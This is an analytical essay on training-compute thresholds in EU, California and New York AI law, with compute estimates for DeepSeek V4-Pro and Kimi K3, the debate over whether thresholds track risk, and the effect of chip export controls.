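According to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of July 2026), the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities". The Act classes such a model as one "with systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

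The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate a model's total training compute. They don't bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Providers should count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of any synthetic data they keep private, including discarded samples. Every operation counts equally whatever its precision, so DeepSeek-V4's use of 4-bit experts doesn't reduce its total. Compute from the same provider's later work on a model is added to that model's total, so an update can take it over the threshold after release.

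Providers may leave failed experiments, evaluations and the training of reward models out of their compute count. They may also leave out the training of a parent model used in distillation. A company could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, distil it into one that takes 5 × 10^24, and count only the compute used to train the smaller model and to generate examples for it with the parent.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers of such models must publish a transparency report for each one and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

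New York ended up with nearly the same definition. Its RAISE Act originally covered models that both exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed an amendment in March 2026. The text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has no cost test and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also defines a large developer by revenue, whereas the earlier version used compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

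| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10^25 floating-point operations | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Same as California |
| Extra test for the heaviest duties | None | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Capable model below the line | Commission can designate it | No route | No route |
| Who can move the line | Commission, by delegated act | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Legislature, with yearly advice from an office in the Department of Financial Services from 2028 |

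### Two open models near the European line

DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on about 33 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 3 per cent below the European threshold, a gap smaller than the rule's margin of error. Whether V4-Pro falls under the presumption therefore depends on choices that would hardly matter for most other purposes.

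| Method of counting | FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant of 5 instead of 6 | 8.1 × 10^24 | No |
| 6ND, pre-training only | 9.7 × 10^24 | No |
| 6ND plus 6 per cent for post-training, as for DeepSeek-R1 | 1.03 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 6ND plus 10 per cent, the largest gap Hoffmann and colleagues found | 1.07 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Constant of 8 instead of 6 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 6ND with total parameters (a mistake) | 3.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

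DeepSeek would reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold by adding 3 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which is enough for the model to generate and train on about 760 billion tokens at eight operations per active parameter per token. Attention and private synthetic data would add more compute, so V4-Pro is probably over the threshold. But because the guidelines accept an error of 30 per cent, an honest provider could report a figure on either side of it. A reported 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP would be consistent with a true value anywhere from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25.

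The guidelines also make larger mistakes possible. They give the 6ND formula for "some dense" models and define the parameter count as the total, so a provider who applied the formula to V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, would get the figure in the last row of the table. The correct method for such a model is the guidelines' more general one, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass.

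The guidelines' footnote on when attention compute is small enough to ignore appears to contain an error. It tells providers to check that the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the context length, but the formula the guidelines cite, from Kaplan and colleagues, uses the model's width instead of its parameter count. At a context of a million tokens, one-twelfth is about 83,000, so any model with a billion parameters passes the footnote's test. Kimi K2, with a width of 7,168, would fail the correct test, and its attention would take about 15 times as much compute as its parameter operations at that length. Few developers do much training on texts that long, but 6ND will understate training compute more as reinforcement learning moves to longer contexts.

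The uncertainty about Kimi K3 is in the number of training tokens. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would reach the European limit of 10^25 FLOP at 16 trillion tokens, or at 12 trillion if the constant is 8 and 19 trillion if it is 5. Pre-training K3 on the 15.5 trillion tokens Moonshot used for K2 would take 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as V4-Pro. Pre-training it on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4 would take twice the European limit. With long-context training and reinforcement learning included, K3 is very likely above that limit. Neither model is near the American limits. K3 would have needed 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

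No official classification of either model appears to be public. The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), a year after their obligations began to apply. The obligations also cover companies outside the EU that make a model available there, including by offering it for download.

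The result matters more to an open developer than to a closed one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models under a free and open-source licence need not write technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU, provided they publish the model's weights and architecture and don't charge for it. They lose these exemptions if the model has systemic risk. Efficiency also affects companies that modify open models, because they normally become providers themselves if their fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B but only 3.2 × 10^24 for V4-Pro.

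### The case against thresholds and the case for them

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, distillation and longer reasoning when the model is used all raise capability while adding little or nothing to training compute, and small recent models regularly outperform much larger, older ones. In her view, scaling laws don't justify the thresholds either, because they predict a model's average error on text far better than they predict when it will acquire a particular dangerous skill. She concludes that the thresholds then in use were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk.

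Later evidence mostly supports her premises. Mertens and colleagues found that a major developer's most efficient models need about a fortieth of the compute its least efficient ones need to get the same result. Some of that spread comes from errors in the data, but it is four times as large as the gap between the European and American compute thresholds.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but defend it as a first filter. Regulators would use it to decide which models to examine, then choose safeguards based on the examination. Compute has practical advantages over the alternatives for this purpose, because a developer knows it before training starts, can estimate it cheaply, and can't easily disguise a very large run. The European Commission gives similar reasons in its guidelines. Providers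 must estimate their total training compute before the main run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will cross the compute threshold, so officials can know about a model months before anyone can test it.

Hooker's evidence that a model below a compute threshold may be dangerous is compatible with Heim and Koessler's argument, which requires only that models above the threshold merit scrutiny. The two positions conflict when a law has no other way to cover a capable model. For this reason, Hooker's objection applies more strongly to American state law than to European law. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

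Heim and Koessler list outsiders' ability to verify compute as one of its advantages, but this holds better for open-weight models than for closed ones. Anyone can check V4-Pro's total from its published dimensions and token count, whereas outside estimates for GPT-4.5 span a factor of about five. A regulator can demand a closed developer's records, but only if it already has reason to ask.

### Missed models and needless coverage

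Fixed thresholds miss some capable models because training has become more efficient. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, and has an ECI of 148.2. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the threshold but scores 19 points lower. Among closed models, OpenAI's o4-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP, yet it scores 9 points higher than GPT-4.5, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10^26. If Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5 is right, the American definition would include GPT-4.5 but exclude GPT-5, its much stronger successor.

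Compute thresholds cover models that don't need to be covered mainly because computing budgets have grown. The European Commission chose 10^25 FLOP to capture the most advanced models, when a handful of companies made them and it estimated that a training run of that size cost tens of millions. At the cost per operation that DeepSeek reported for V3, such a run costs about $16 million. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would exceed the threshold within months. Many of them will be far less capable than the most advanced models.

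The AI Act has remedies for both weak models above the compute threshold and capable models below it, but they work at different speeds. The provider of a weak model above the threshold can submit benchmark results to argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof and must keep meeting its obligations while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the classification depends on capability.

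If a capable model falls below the compute threshold, the Commission has to notice it, gather evidence and designate it, and the provider's obligations begin only when the Commission notifies it of the designation. If the model is open-weight, thousands of people may have copied it by then, and the provider cannot recall those copies. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), published a month after DeepSeek-R1 came out, described the Commission as under-resourced for this work.

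If all developers become more efficient together, training compute still ranks their models correctly, and legislators can adjust for the change by setting a new threshold. But if one developer needs only a fifth of another's compute to reach the same capability, a single threshold can't fit both. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the less efficient developer corresponds to 2 × 10^24 FLOP for the other, and any single threshold between these values will misclassify some models from at least one of them.

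### Moving the line, testing models and regulating companies

Proposals to lower thresholds over time have to specify what the thresholds should track. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023. If methods improve threefold a year, the capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 takes about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. If they improve sixfold a year, it takes about 5 × 10^22, which is below the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A threshold that low would cover a great many small, harmless models. If the aim is instead to cover only the largest runs, and compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the threshold should have risen to about 7 × 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

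The AI Act supports the higher figure, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the guidelines don't use a fixed level of capability. SB 53 has provisions that support either figure. It defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, such as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, and expert help with a biological weapon remains dangerous when a stronger model appears. But the Department of Technology must also recommend definitions that keep the law aimed at models "at the frontier". Following that instruction would raise the threshold while efficiency gains allowed smaller training runs to produce the dangerous capabilities.

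Hooker suggests combining thresholds that adjust to the models released each year with other measures of risk. This would at least replace occasional political decisions with a routine one. The European Commission can already act but has been slow to do so. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Raising the threshold alone would reduce needless coverage but miss even more of the efficient models.

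Capability tests directly measure what the law is meant to regulate, but they raise the same difficulties as comparing models by benchmark. A regulator would have to decide which tests to use, how many tokens to allow and who runs them. Tests also come after training, so they can't give the early warning that makes compute attractive as a measure. The sensible arrangement is a low compute threshold that triggers only notification and testing, with heavier duties depending on the results. This is close to what Heim and Koessler propose, and it places little burden on developers if the test is short.

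Rules that apply to companies rather than individual models would cover different cases. GPT-5's final training run was fairly small, but OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute the year before. A rule based on such spending would cover all of OpenAI's models without anyone estimating their FLOP, but it would miss efficient small developers. A threshold of $1 billion a year, for example, would exclude both MiniMax and Z.ai. The revenue test in California and New York applies only to companies that have already crossed 10^26 FLOP, so a company whose models all stay below that line has no duties under either law, however high its revenue.

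### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China on a related inference, that a country with fewer chips will produce less capable models. Models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to contradict this, but in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), written before either company was well known, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained why such models may not.

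They distinguish two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, can reach a higher level with the same budget. Suppose one developer has 10^24 FLOP and another has 10^25, and a new method makes both six times as efficient. The smaller developer now has effective compute of 6 × 10^24, more than half of what the larger one had before. But the larger one now has 6 × 10^25, so the gap is still tenfold, or about 9 ECI points at Ho and colleagues' average conversion rate.

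On this view, restricting chips can delay a capability but can't prevent it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year and budgets stay fixed, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level in about 15 months. If both budgets also grow 4.1-fold a year, it takes about nine months. CAISI put V4-Pro eight months behind, roughly the lag a tenfold compute shortage would produce even if DeepSeek's methods were no better than anyone else's. Epoch AI's average lag of four months would require some advantage in efficiency, help from distillation, or a smaller compute shortage. Both growth rates are rough, so the calculation shows only that effective chip controls are compatible with near-parity after several months.

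A delay can still be valuable. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the largest compute owners to find new dangerous capabilities first, which gives them and their governments time to prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This works only if those owners look for the dangers and share what they find. Because the capabilities would still spread later, controls on chips don't remove the need to prepare for wide access.

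The performance effect depends on good methods reaching the leading developers, which published technical reports make likely. More compute is also less of an advantage on tasks that a weaker model already does well enough. For example, a model that can write a working exploit is dangerous even if a better model exists.

Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argues, in comments reported by The Decoder, that export controls and American companies' enormous investments rest on a single assumption, that computing power determines capability. She says a shortage of GPUs forced the Chinese developer Moonshot to innovate, for example by building software called Mooncake. If she is right, controls may have made Chinese developers more efficient than they would otherwise have become.

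Because many past innovations needed little compute, Barnett expects that American controls will not slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already have enough hardware. On current trends, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, fewer than the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. But his figures leave out post-training research and the compute needed to prove that an idea works at full scale. A state with enough chips to invent a method may also have too few to use it in a run of 10^26 FLOP.

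The evidence that chip scarcity makes training more efficient is even weaker. DeepSeek responded to restricted hardware by hiding slow communication between H800s, but this saved chip-hours, not training FLOP. Nobody can observe what DeepSeek or Moonshot would have invented with more chips. K3 is a poor test case because Moonshot may have had more chips than the argument assumes, given its rented capacity abroad and the restricted servers that the White House alleges it bought.

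The chip shortage may hurt most when a developer serves its model. Somaia accepts that a small laboratory may train a frontier model cheaply and still lack the money to run it for customers. The Decoder reports that K3 is too large for a single eight-chip Nvidia B200 server even in 4-bit form. K3 costs an average of $0.94 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which competes with Moonshot, calls it "very token hungry". A developer that uses few FLOP in its final training run is still exposed to export controls if it needs scarce chips to serve the model.
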